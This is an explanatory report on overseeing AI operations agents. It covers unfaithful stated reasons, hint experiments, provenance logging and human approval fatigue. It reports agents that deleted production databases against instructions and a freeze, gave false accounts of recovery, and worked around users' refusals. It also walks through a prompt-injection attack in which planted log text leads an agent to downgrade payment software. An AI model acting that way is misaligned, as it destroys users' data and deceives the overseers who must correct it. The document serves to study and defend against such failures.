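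| Stated reasons | "Version 42 broke the discount field, so version 41 should work." | Run both versions in staging. | Whether this reasoning led to the rollback |
| Computation | Given the alert, logs and release history, the model selected the tokens of a rollback request. | Run the agent again with one input changed. | How the model combined its inputs |

A reasoning trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's text, tool calls and results, contains both what the agent did and the reasons it gave. In the web shop's trace, the rollback request is a fact, while the sentence about the discount field is the model's account of why it made the request. That account can be correct about the shop without explaining the agent's choice. If the agent had a stored note recommending a rollback whenever checkout fails, it might have followed the note whatever the logs contained. Nobody would notice this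 time because the rollback works, but if an expired certificate caused the failures next month, the agent would roll back a healthy release.

### Before approval, during the incident and afterwards

Anand and colleagues write that operators must be able to verify and understand a language model's rationale for an action it selects. An engineer deciding whether to approve a rollback mostly needs the exact command and the evidence for it, because she can check both within minutes. The agent's stated reasons help her decide which records to look up, but they are not further evidence.

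The engineer can work faster if the agent's report separates what it checked from what it assumed. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes this format at the network-equipment maker Westermo, where agents analyse failed overnight tests. Separate fields give the most likely root cause, the agent's confidence, its unverified assumptions and the information it lacked. In the web shop, the assumptions field might contain "version 41 still works with the current database", which the engineer should check before a rollback. The confidence field is less useful because it is uncalibrated, and diagnoses marked "90%" may be right much less than 90% of the time.

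During the incident, the record of the agent's actions matters most. If orders keep failing after the rollback, then before trying another repair the engineer has to know whether the rollback ran and what else the agent changed. She should check this in the server's log, since agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

After an agent makes a mistake, an investigator wants to know whether it will make the same one again. To find out, she has to learn what led to the choice, which requires a record of everything the model read and a way to run the decision again.

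### How researchers test whether stated reasons are faithful

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision, but it can still be false about the system. When Pasquini's agent cited the planted log entry as its reason for the repair, its explanation was probably faithful, because the planted text probably did lead it to choose that repair. An agent can also give a correct account of an outage even though that account had no influence on what it did.

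Researchers test faithfulness by changing one input. For example, they could run the agent on the web shop's ticket with and without an engineer's comment, "I bet it's the new release". If the agent blames the release only when the comment is there, the comment influenced the diagnosis. An explanation that cites only the discount errors would then be unfaithful because it omits the comment, even though the errors are real.

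Agents can give different answers to identical requests, so a fair test needs many runs. Let *P*₁ be the share of runs that blame the release when the comment is present, and *P*₀ the share when it is absent. The comment is then responsible for at least

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)/*P*₁

of the diagnoses that blame the release when the comment is present. If the shares are 90% and 40%, that is at least five in nine. The test can't identify which five, so after a single incident an investigator learns only that the comment was more likely than not to have made the difference.

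### What the tests have found

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the older experiments. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it. The effect of these alterations varied widely between tasks. Chen and colleagues then tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

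Young repeated the last of these tests on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young left one hint, which only reordered the options, out of the main analysis. With the other five, the models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. On average, 69.7% of the explanations did, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hints more often.

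The type of hint mattered a great deal, and some of the hints resemble text that an operations agent reads:

| Hint in the experiment | Similar text in operations | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | The agent's stored notes on a similar incident | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | A senior engineer's guess in the ticket | 53.9% |
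| A data tag lists this as the answer | An alert label that names a suspected service | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | A health check that the agent has to satisfy | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | No close equivalent | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least often are the ones most like stored notes and colleagues' opinions, which are routine in incident response. The comparison is loose because a multiple-choice question is much simpler than an outage. Still, it suggests that if an engineer shares her guess and the agent agrees without mentioning it, she should not assume that the agent reached the same view independently.

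These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young also used a looser method, which accepted certain keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. Its average was 82.6%. For the professor hint, the looser method gave 97.3% and the stricter one 53.9%, because the models almost always mentioned the professor but often didn't present his opinion as the reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a different standard of judgment and possible updates to the model.

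An agent's final answer can also reveal less than its chain of thought about what influenced its decision. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The questions called for only one option, so the models had little reason to discuss hints in the answer. Even so, a short incident summary may omit the influence an engineer would most want to know about.

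*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers planted a sentence in models' chains of thought telling them to leave something out, such as Einstein from an answer that would normally include him. Some of the planted sentences gave a mild justification, and others gave an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. The planted text changed the models' answers, but the models did not disclose its influence.

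An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that it only needs to correlate with dangerous behaviour. If an agent writes that it is going to delete a volume, a monitor can stop it without knowing the real reason. However, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, so operators can't count on this method improving with each new model.

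None of these experiments tested an agent during an outage. In Young's test, a model read one question with one hint, but an operations agent may combine dozens of query results, and its choice may depend on several of them together. The results therefore don't measure how often operations agents' explanations are faithful, but they are a good reason not to treat an agent's explanation as a record of what caused its decision.

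### The PocketOS agent's confession

The best-known explanation from an agent that damaged a production system is the "confession" the PocketOS agent wrote when Crane questioned it. Financial Express's *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes it at length.

An investigator could check several of the agent's statements because they are about events. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which the investigator could check in the conversation. It also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and a complete list of its tool calls would show whether that is true. It quoted the rule about git commands, which the investigator could look up in its instructions.

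The agent's most important statement is that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. A log of tool calls cannot confirm this, because it does not record guesses. The model wrote the statement after the deletion, when the conversation already contained the request, its result and Crane's question. Anyone who read that conversation could infer that the agent must have assumed the volume was safe to delete, and the model could have made the same inference about itself.

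The wording may also come from the conversation. The confession opens by quoting "NEVER F**ING GUESS!", apparently one of the agent's instructions, and adds that the agent guessed. A model with that rule in its context would probably describe its mistake as a guess when asked what went wrong, whatever had caused the deletion. An investigator could test this by giving the same conversation to an uninvolved model and asking it for a first-person explanation. If the two explanations were similar, the confession would provide little information beyond what was already in the conversation.

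The tone of an agent's explanation is even weaker evidence of how it made its decision. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that coding agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. A model that tends to agree with its user will probably apologise to an angry one, so "I violated every principle I was given" does not show that the agent considered any principle before it acted.

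The model's confession after the deletion shows that it could list the missing checks when asked. Operators could therefore try asking for the same list before a destructive command runs. This might work less well, because the model would not yet have evidence that something had gone wrong.

### What the Replit agent said about recovery

In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a live database and gave a false account that could have made the damage worse. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorized commands and wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing.

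An investigator could confirm from the query log that the results were empty. "Panicked" is a word a person might use in the same position, but the log can't show that anything like panic occurred in the model.

The agent also made a false claim about Replit's platform when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune, Lemkin recovered the data himself. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the company's "checkpoints", saved earlier states of a project, had reversed the deletion. Before it was clear that the data could be recovered, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

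If a user had believed the agent, they might have started rebuilding the database by hand or overwritten recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements. An operator in his position should look for backups in the platform's controls or ask the provider, because an agent that has just misjudged a system is not a reliable source on how to restore it.

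Lemkin's questions probably also shaped what the agent wrote. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated the agent and had it write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. A request for an apology presupposes guilt, so the letter is not independent evidence of it.

Developers may be able to make such accounts more reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes an MIT Technology Review report on a model that OpenAI trained to explain how it carried out a task and admit any bad behaviour. The model admits it most of the time. Researchers can measure how often these confessions are accurate on tasks where they already know what the model did. Nobody has comparable figures for the improvised accounts at PocketOS and Replit.

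### Logging a diagnosis in stages and replaying it

An investigator who can't rely on the agent's account can rerun its work. It helps if the agent saved its results at fixed points, because she can then change one of them and see what follows. Wang, Liao and Wu (2026), in *STAR*, built a system of this kind for root-cause analysis. It divides a diagnosis into four stages and saves the output of each:

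1. The evidence package contains the time window, the services under examination and a numbered list of findings.
2. The hypothesis set lists possible causes, each with the numbers of the findings that support it.
3. The analysis structure traces how each fault could have spread through the system.
4. The decision report ranks the causes and proposes tests or repairs.

STAR checks each stage against the telemetry and a map of the system. For instance, it checks whether the time window includes the start of the problem and whether each supposed cause came before its effect. If the overall score is too low, a language model proposes corrections to individual stages. STAR applies a correction, reruns all later stages and scores the result. When the diagnosis has serious faults, STAR looks for the earliest stage where a correction brings a clear improvement.

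Suppose an expired certificate caused failures in the web shop, but the agent attributed them to version 42 because the agent's time window started after the certificate expired. Lowering the confidence in the decision report would not help, since the certificate appears nowhere in the evidence. If STAR widens the time window and reruns the other three stages, the certificate can appear among the hypotheses. If the diagnosis then changes, the investigator has good evidence that the narrow window led to the mistake. This evidence is stronger than the agent's own account because she has seen how widening the window changes the diagnosis.

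Wang and colleagues added STAR to two existing agent workflows, mABC and RCAgent. With GPT-5, the share of cases in which the first answer named the right cause rose considerably:

| Workflow | Test data | Without STAR | With STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Public benchmark with planted faults | 37.2% | 56.2% |
| mABC | Real incidents at one company | 38.7% | 58.2% |
| RCAgent | Public benchmark with planted faults | 23.8% | 48.7% |
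| RCAgent | Real incidents at one company | 26.6% | 50.1% |

When the researchers planted a reasoning error in a known stage, STAR's accuracy in identifying that stage ranged from 79% for the analysis structure to 89% for the evidence package.

Wang and colleagues also tested STAR on diagnoses they knew to be wrong, and it corrected 61.8% of mABC's benchmark errors in one round and all but 7.2% within three. If it did equally well in normal use, mABC's accuracy would rise from 37.2% to about 95%, but the table shows a rise to only 56.2%. One possible reason is that STAR accepts any diagnosis with a high enough score, and the score measures consistency with the evidence, which doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is right. In a real incident nobody knows in advance which diagnoses are wrong, so the table is the better guide to how well STAR would perform.

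Wang and colleagues also do not report how much time or money STAR's repairs took. STAR needed 1.41 rounds on average to repair mABC's wrong diagnoses on the benchmark, but one round can involve several trial corrections, each with its own rerun. The models they used date from 2025. The best agents of 2026 identify the right component far more often, so their accuracy has less room to improve. Staged logs would still help an investigator find out why such an agent failed.

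To make replay possible in production, the operator has to store the agent's queries and their results, because the same queries may return different data a week later. The replay must also not repeat a rollback or deletion on the live system. An investigator can safely repeat a diagnosis from stored telemetry, but she needs a test copy of the system to study what a repair did.

*EAIR* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of cooperating agents. An auditor agent reads the record of a failed workflow and identifies where the failure arose, without seeing the researchers' notes on how they set up or scored the experiment. A second agent changes the controls that the diagnosis points to, a third reviews the change, and the researchers then test the altered workflow. The auditor's explanation thus becomes a prediction that a particular change will prevent the failure, which the test can show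 to be wrong.

### Tracing outside text to a later action

Replay works only if the investigator knows which input to change. In an attack, the text that caused the damage may have entered the system days earlier. Suppose that on Monday a visitor to the web shop plants a false diagnosis of the payment software in a failed request. The agent reads it and saves a summary in its notes. On Thursday, during an unrelated incident, the program loads those notes and the agent downgrades the payment software. Thursday's tool calls show the downgrade and perhaps the note, but not the visitor's request.

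Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia of Google propose in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the program around the model write a record whenever information moves, including when the agent reads a tool result, saves or loads a note, takes an action or passes work to another agent. Each record would identify the pieces of text that went in and came out, their sources and the level of trust the program assigns to them. An investigator could start from Thursday's downgrade and follow the records back to Monday's failed request.

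Because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, the program writes these records itself and keeps them where the agent can't change them. Each record also includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous record. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record, so the change can be detected.

The records can also show whether a rule was still in the agent's text when the agent broke it. When a long session exceeds the model's text limit, the program replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If compaction had removed Lemkin's freeze from the Replit agent's text, the agent would have broken a rule it could no longer read. An investigator would then fix the compaction, since a more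 strongly worded rule could disappear in the same way.

Writing a basic record typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds in Shah and Kathrotia's tests, and the average record took up 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte. That figure excludes the full text of logs and conversations, which the operator has to store separately. Some checks, such as whether a summary preserved the meaning of a rule, require another call to a model, which takes much more time and computation.

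Shah and Kathrotia tested the method on 240 sequences of agent steps, half of them with a planted fault such as an injected instruction or a reused approval. Their records led to the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty sequences, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for a common format for tracing agents. Without the links between pieces of text, the method's score fell to 48.3%.

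The comparison favours the new records because the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose those kinds of fault. They also have not yet tested the method on live models in production. The poor result for ordinary logs is easier to believe because it agrees with an independent test they cite, in which the best of three methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of failures.

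Even a complete chain of records proves only that the visitor's text reached the model before the downgrade. The agent might have downgraded the software without it. To find out, the investigator has to use the records to identify the text, remove it, and replay Thursday's decision several times, as in a faithfulness test.

Even then, she can miss something that influenced the decision. Servers often store intermediate results for text a model has already processed, to save time on the next request. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which stored results from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed the problem in every case, but many commercial providers don't let customers see them.

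### Whether good results make reasons unnecessary

Demanding faithful explanations from agents may seem unfair, since people don't give them either. A comment under misk's forum post *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* calls confident false accounts one of the most human things about AI and compares them to those of split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated. When researchers show an instruction only to the hemisphere that can't speak, the patient may follow it and then invent a reason that they sincerely believe. Healthy people also justify decisions after the fact, including engineers who restarted a server on a hunch. Companies still trust an engineer who has handled a hundred incidents well. On this view, an operator should judge an agent by its results too, and spend money on tests instead of explanations.

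This argument is convincing for actions that are frequent and easy to undo. With the costs assumed earlier, an agent should roll back a release without asking first only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Eleven correct rollbacks in a row would establish this with 95% confidence, because an agent that was right only 75% of the time would have about a 4% (0.75^11) chance of such a run. A busy company could collect that evidence within weeks without relying on the agent's explanations.

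The threshold for deleting a production volume was 99.7%, which by the same calculation requires about 1,080 correct deletions in a row. A company that deletes one production volume a month would need 90 years to reach that number, and a single failure could destroy its database. A short run of good results can also include lucky guesses.

Operators can run more trials in simulation. They can test an agent on a thousand volumes, or repeat one decision many times with a single input changed. This makes agents easier to study than engineers, whom no company would put through so many trials. But the results are useful only if the test system reproduces whatever causes the mistake in the real one. At PocketOS, the crucial detail was an identifier that didn't show which environment it belonged to. An attacker will also look for situations that the tests left out.

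Rare, irreversible actions therefore need a case-by-case check, such as looking up the target first. A better explanation would not have replaced that check at PocketOS, because even a faithful account of why the volume seemed safe to delete would have rested on the same false belief.

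## Human approval and how the three risks combine

The engineer who approves a rare, irreversible action is usually the one who has to check it. She can stop a false diagnosis, a mistaken target or a repair suggested by an attacker before it does damage, but only if she notices the agent's mistake. Her approval adds little protection if she knows only what the agent has told her.

### What a reviewer has to know

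Before an engineer approves the rollback of the web shop's checkout service, she should be able to tell whether version 42 caused the errors and whether the command targets the live service. She should also be able to tell what else the rollback will change, whether she can reverse it, and whether customers will lose more if she waits. She can check these things without relying on the agent's report, by looking at the release history, the cluster's records, the database changes in version 42 and the current rate of failed orders.

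A typical approval prompt gives her much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, notes that prompts show commands but not what they will do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows any code in that script to run. In 31 of the reports, users had approved a prompt that gave them too little information.

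Even a more detailed proposal needs a reviewer who knows the system. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) test a read-only diagnostic agent for Kubernetes on ten planted faults. The agent named the right cause every time, but two of its ten sets of recommended fixes failed the test of whether an engineer could carry them out as written. One included a command for Amazon's registry of software images, although the image came from a different registry. Two raters gave this fix full marks, and only a practising on-call engineer noticed the mistake.

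Checking the evidence an agent cites doesn't always help either. For one network fault in *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a model named the right cause in all five runs but never cited the evidence that demonstrated it. An engineer who followed the citations would have examined the wrong component, and might then have rejected a correct diagnosis or approved it for a bad reason.

### How closely people look before they approve

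Most of the evidence on approvals comes from coding agents. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a figure of 93% and summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Growing trust is one explanation, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that people also set more ambitious tasks over time and that the product improved.

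A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only two actions in a thousand are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all actions. Somebody has to plant a harmful action to find out whether reviewers would notice it.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

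Approval fatigue, in which people who answer many harmless requests stop reading them, would produce this decline. However, fatigue may not account for all of it, because testers who click quickly may also reach more prompts, and Anthropic does not explain how the research company chose when to show the dangerous one. The testers also worked in a test environment, while an engineer on call has to repair whatever she breaks. Anthropic published the result to support an automatic check that replaces most prompts, which gives it an interest in a low figure. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands operations engineers would catch. But even reviewers who caught three times as many would still miss more than half.

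Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 38% of whom worked on production systems. The survey covered seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. This matters for operations because a command can delete a database without leaving a trace in the code the developer later inspects.

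Knowing about the danger didn't make these developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. A diff may help because it gives the reviewer something concrete to check.

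Scrutiny also seems to decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had proposed for public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward all code. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to check this.

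On-call engineers have less time than any of these reviewers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. The pressure also affects work less urgent than an outage. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), eight on-call engineers had to review an agent's changes to their runbooks, a task that has low priority during an incident. If a hurried reviewer approves a false instruction, that instruction can mislead the agent in every later incident where it uses the runbook.

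### When an answer ends the search

Fatigue makes people stop reading, but automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, can affect even someone who reads carefully. The clearest measurement comes from a security study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which professional analysts each reviewed 25 reported emails to pick out the malicious ones. One group of 56 saw a Microsoft agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without the agent. Bono, who works for Microsoft, planted errors in the agent's output, for example by clearing a malicious email with the kind of justification the agent would give for a harmless one.

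Analysts with the agent missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. When the agent raised a false alarm, the two groups did about equally well, as 54% of analysts with the agent and 48% of those without it judged a harmless email malicious. Analysts may see less reason to keep investigating after an all-clear than after an alarm. An agent's diagnosis of an outage can have the same effect as an all-clear, because an engineer who believes she knows the cause has little reason to look for another.

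Relying on the agent was generally reasonable. Analysts with the agent knew that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and they cleared 86% of the emails that it had correctly cleared, compared with 65% in the control group. The harm was concentrated in the few cases where the agent was wrong, which are the cases where a company needs a reviewer.

The size of the effect varies across other experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found a much weaker effect or none. This is a good reason to expect operations engineers to do better than Anthropic's testers, although Bono's analysts were also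 professionals.

The evidence from operations engineers comes from interviews, which can't measure how many errors they would catch. Senja and colleagues showed six on-call engineers some of their agent's reports. All six used its diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned its recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". Their doubts were reasonable, given the fix for the wrong registry, but trusting the diagnosis is also risky, because a harmful repair looks sensible to anyone who has accepted a false cause.

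The engineers estimated that the agent would save them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine faults. The agent is therefore most useful to engineers who know little about the failing system, who are also the reviewers least able to notice when the agent is wrong.

### Explanations and the reviewer's confidence

A false but plausible explanation could make a reviewer more likely to approve a mistake, while a weak one might alert her to it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on 308 members of the public, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Participants agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time when the model gave no explanation and 82.8% of the time when it gave one. They were also more confident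 when they saw an explanation.

Links to sources worked better, reducing agreement with wrong answers to 68.2% when there was no explanation. With both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation undid most of the benefit. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. They also agreed less often when an explanation contradicted itself.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was essentially unchanged by the explanation, but their confidence rose. In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test.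 Those who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%.

One likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. She can compare each step of the explanation with the question and find the flaw. With a factual question, she needs information from elsewhere, and a well-written explanation may persuade her that she doesn't. Diagnosing an outage is closer to the factual question. If the agent left the expired certificate out of its report, she can't tell from the report alone whether version 42 caused the errors.

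These experiments used lay people and short questions, so the percentages don't carry over to engineers. But they suggest that an approval screen should link each claim to the original record and keep persuasive prose short. Confidence labels also need care. Because models judge their own confidence poorly, Senja and colleagues calculated the label from the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and the number of other sources it had found. A query that returned a planted log line would count as a success and could raise the label. One engineer they interviewed worried that a high label, shown early, would send the whole team in the wrong direction.

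### A planted cause at the web shop

In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated, the false diagnosis comes from text written by an outsider. A hypothetical incident one night at the web shop shows how hallucination and limited explainability can then make a reviewer more likely to accept that diagnosis.

At 02:10 a visitor floods the payment page with malformed requests. In one field, the visitor has written that the current payment software rejects valid cards and that the previous version works. The current software has no such fault, but the previous version has a known security hole. The rise in errors triggers the agent, which finds the text in the error log and looks up the version in use, 7.4. It recommends rolling back to 7.3 and wakes the engineer on call.

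| Statement in the agent's report | Where it came from | Is it true? | What a quick check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests have risen from 0.2% to 6% | Metrics, after the attacker caused the rise | Yes | The dashboard agrees |
| The shop runs version 7.4 | The agent's own query | Yes | The release history agrees |
| Version 7.4 rejects valid cards | The visitor's text | No | The log entry exists |
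| The errors began with the upgrade to 7.4 | Nothing: the agent hallucinated it | No | The last hour of data shows only the rise |

The engineer checks three or four details, and each seems correct. If she looked back nine days, to the date of the upgrade, she would see that payments had worked normally until tonight. But she has less reason to look because the hallucinated link between the upgrade and the errors seems to explain the timing. The two true details also make the agent seem thorough.

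The agent's report also doesn't show the engineer how much the diagnosis depended on the visitor's text. It lists the log entry as one piece of evidence among several, although without it the agent might have blamed the malformed requests. She could check by rerunning the diagnosis without the entry, but few engineers would do that at two in the morning while payments appear to be failing. She approves the change, which leaves the shop running software that the attacker knows how to break into.

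The attacker also chose the hour and created the urgency. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down with many requests or show them summaries that look harmless. At the web shop, the attacker could send several floods that each lead to a harmless restart, then one that contains the dangerous advice.

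A reviewer could still stop this attack with checks that don't depend on the agent's account. If she placed a test order and the payment went through, the claim about valid cards would be doubtful. She could also ask who can write to that log field, or search for security notices about version 7.3. Each check takes a few minutes, but she has to think of it while reading a convincing report that presents the investigation as complete.

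### What 10,000 approvals let through

As an illustration with assumed rates, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a year and 0.2% of them, or 20, are harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions would let 2 through, and one who catches 50% would let 10 through. A reviewer with the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers would let about 17 through.

An engineer who reviews 20 proposals a day would see a harmful one about every 25 working days. If each review takes three minutes and she catches 90% of harmful proposals, she spends about 28 hours on review for each harmful action she prevents. That time is well spent if the action would have deleted a production database, but not if it would have restarted the wrong test server.

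Adding a second reviewer looks like a cheap way to reduce the remaining risk. If each reviewer misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that the two together miss 1%, or 0.2 of the 20 harmful actions. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second reviewer misses 10% of the harmful actions that the first reviewer missed only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the first reviewer missed two harmful actions because of a planted log entry, and the second reads the same entry in the same report. She will probably miss them too. Her miss rate for these actions is then close to 100%, and about 2 harmful actions get through instead of 0.2. Adding two more checks that trust the same entry would not reduce that number, although multiplying the miss rates would predict only 0.002.

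Anthropic's experiment offers a rough test of whether human and automatic checks make independent mistakes. Its automatic check examined the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers and missed 116. The testers approved 86.4% of all the commands, so if the mistakes were independent, they should have approved about 100 of those 116. They approved 110. The excess is modest, but nobody had written these commands to fool both a person and a program. An attacker who knows that a company uses several checks has good reason to look for a deception that passes them all.

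Checks add more protection when they use different information. The result of a test order depends on the payment software, not the log, so a false log entry can't change it.

### The case for fewer approvals, and for more

Waiting for approval also harms users. If the web shop receives 1,000 orders an hour and 8% of them fail, it loses 60 orders when an engineer takes 45 minutes to answer, compared with about 7 if she answers in five minutes. The calculation of when an agent should act and when it should ask already favours letting it restart a service without permission.

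Besides causing delay, each unnecessary approval prompt makes users less likely to read the next one carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes users' habit of allowing everything to prompts that are too frequent and too uninformative. User review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports, and in 80 of those, people had switched to automatic approval. Some had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with no real human review.

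People seem to push back more when they have something worth judging. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste or scope rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. Bono similarly recommends having people review only the emails that the agent finds suspicious, because analysts in his trial mostly agreed with the agent when it cleared an email. This saves time, but nobody then checks for threats that the agent has wrongly cleared.

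Anthropic also argues for fewer approval prompts by comparing sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show that prompts made the sessions more dangerous.

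The first argument for more approvals is that researchers have done little testing of agents that change live systems, as Bilal and colleagues found in their survey. None of the six engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed wanted agents to have full autonomy. They would start with a short list of permitted commands and allow more only after a long run of correct results. Even Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

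An agent can also do harm through steps that each look acceptable. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. When a user denies a request, the agent is designed to look for another way to reach the same goal. A user who follows the whole sequence may notice the agent working around her refusal, but she would not see this if she approved only the final command.

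Both arguments can be right, because the case for fewer approvals is strongest for restarts and the case for more is strongest for deletions.

### Every step, by severity, or afterwards

A company can spend its reviewers' time in three ways. To compare them, suppose that 500 of the 10,000 actions are hard to undo and that these include 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose also that a reviewer who sees all 10,000 spends three minutes on each and, because of fatigue, catches half of the harmful ones, while a reviewer who sees only the 500 spends fifteen minutes on each and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them.

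| Arrangement | Hours of review before actions run | Harmful actions that run | Of these, hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | 500 | 10 | 6 |
| Approval by severity | 125 | About 9 | About 1 |
| Supervision after the fact | 0 | 20 | 12 |

Approval by severity takes a quarter of the time that approval of every step takes. It lets through nearly as many harmful actions, but far fewer that engineers cannot reverse. This result assumes that people review better when they have fewer, more important decisions to make. The decline among Anthropic's testers and the rejection rate for plans support that assumption, but neither comes from engineers handling outages.

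Supervision after the fact suits actions that engineers can undo before much harm is done. It requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

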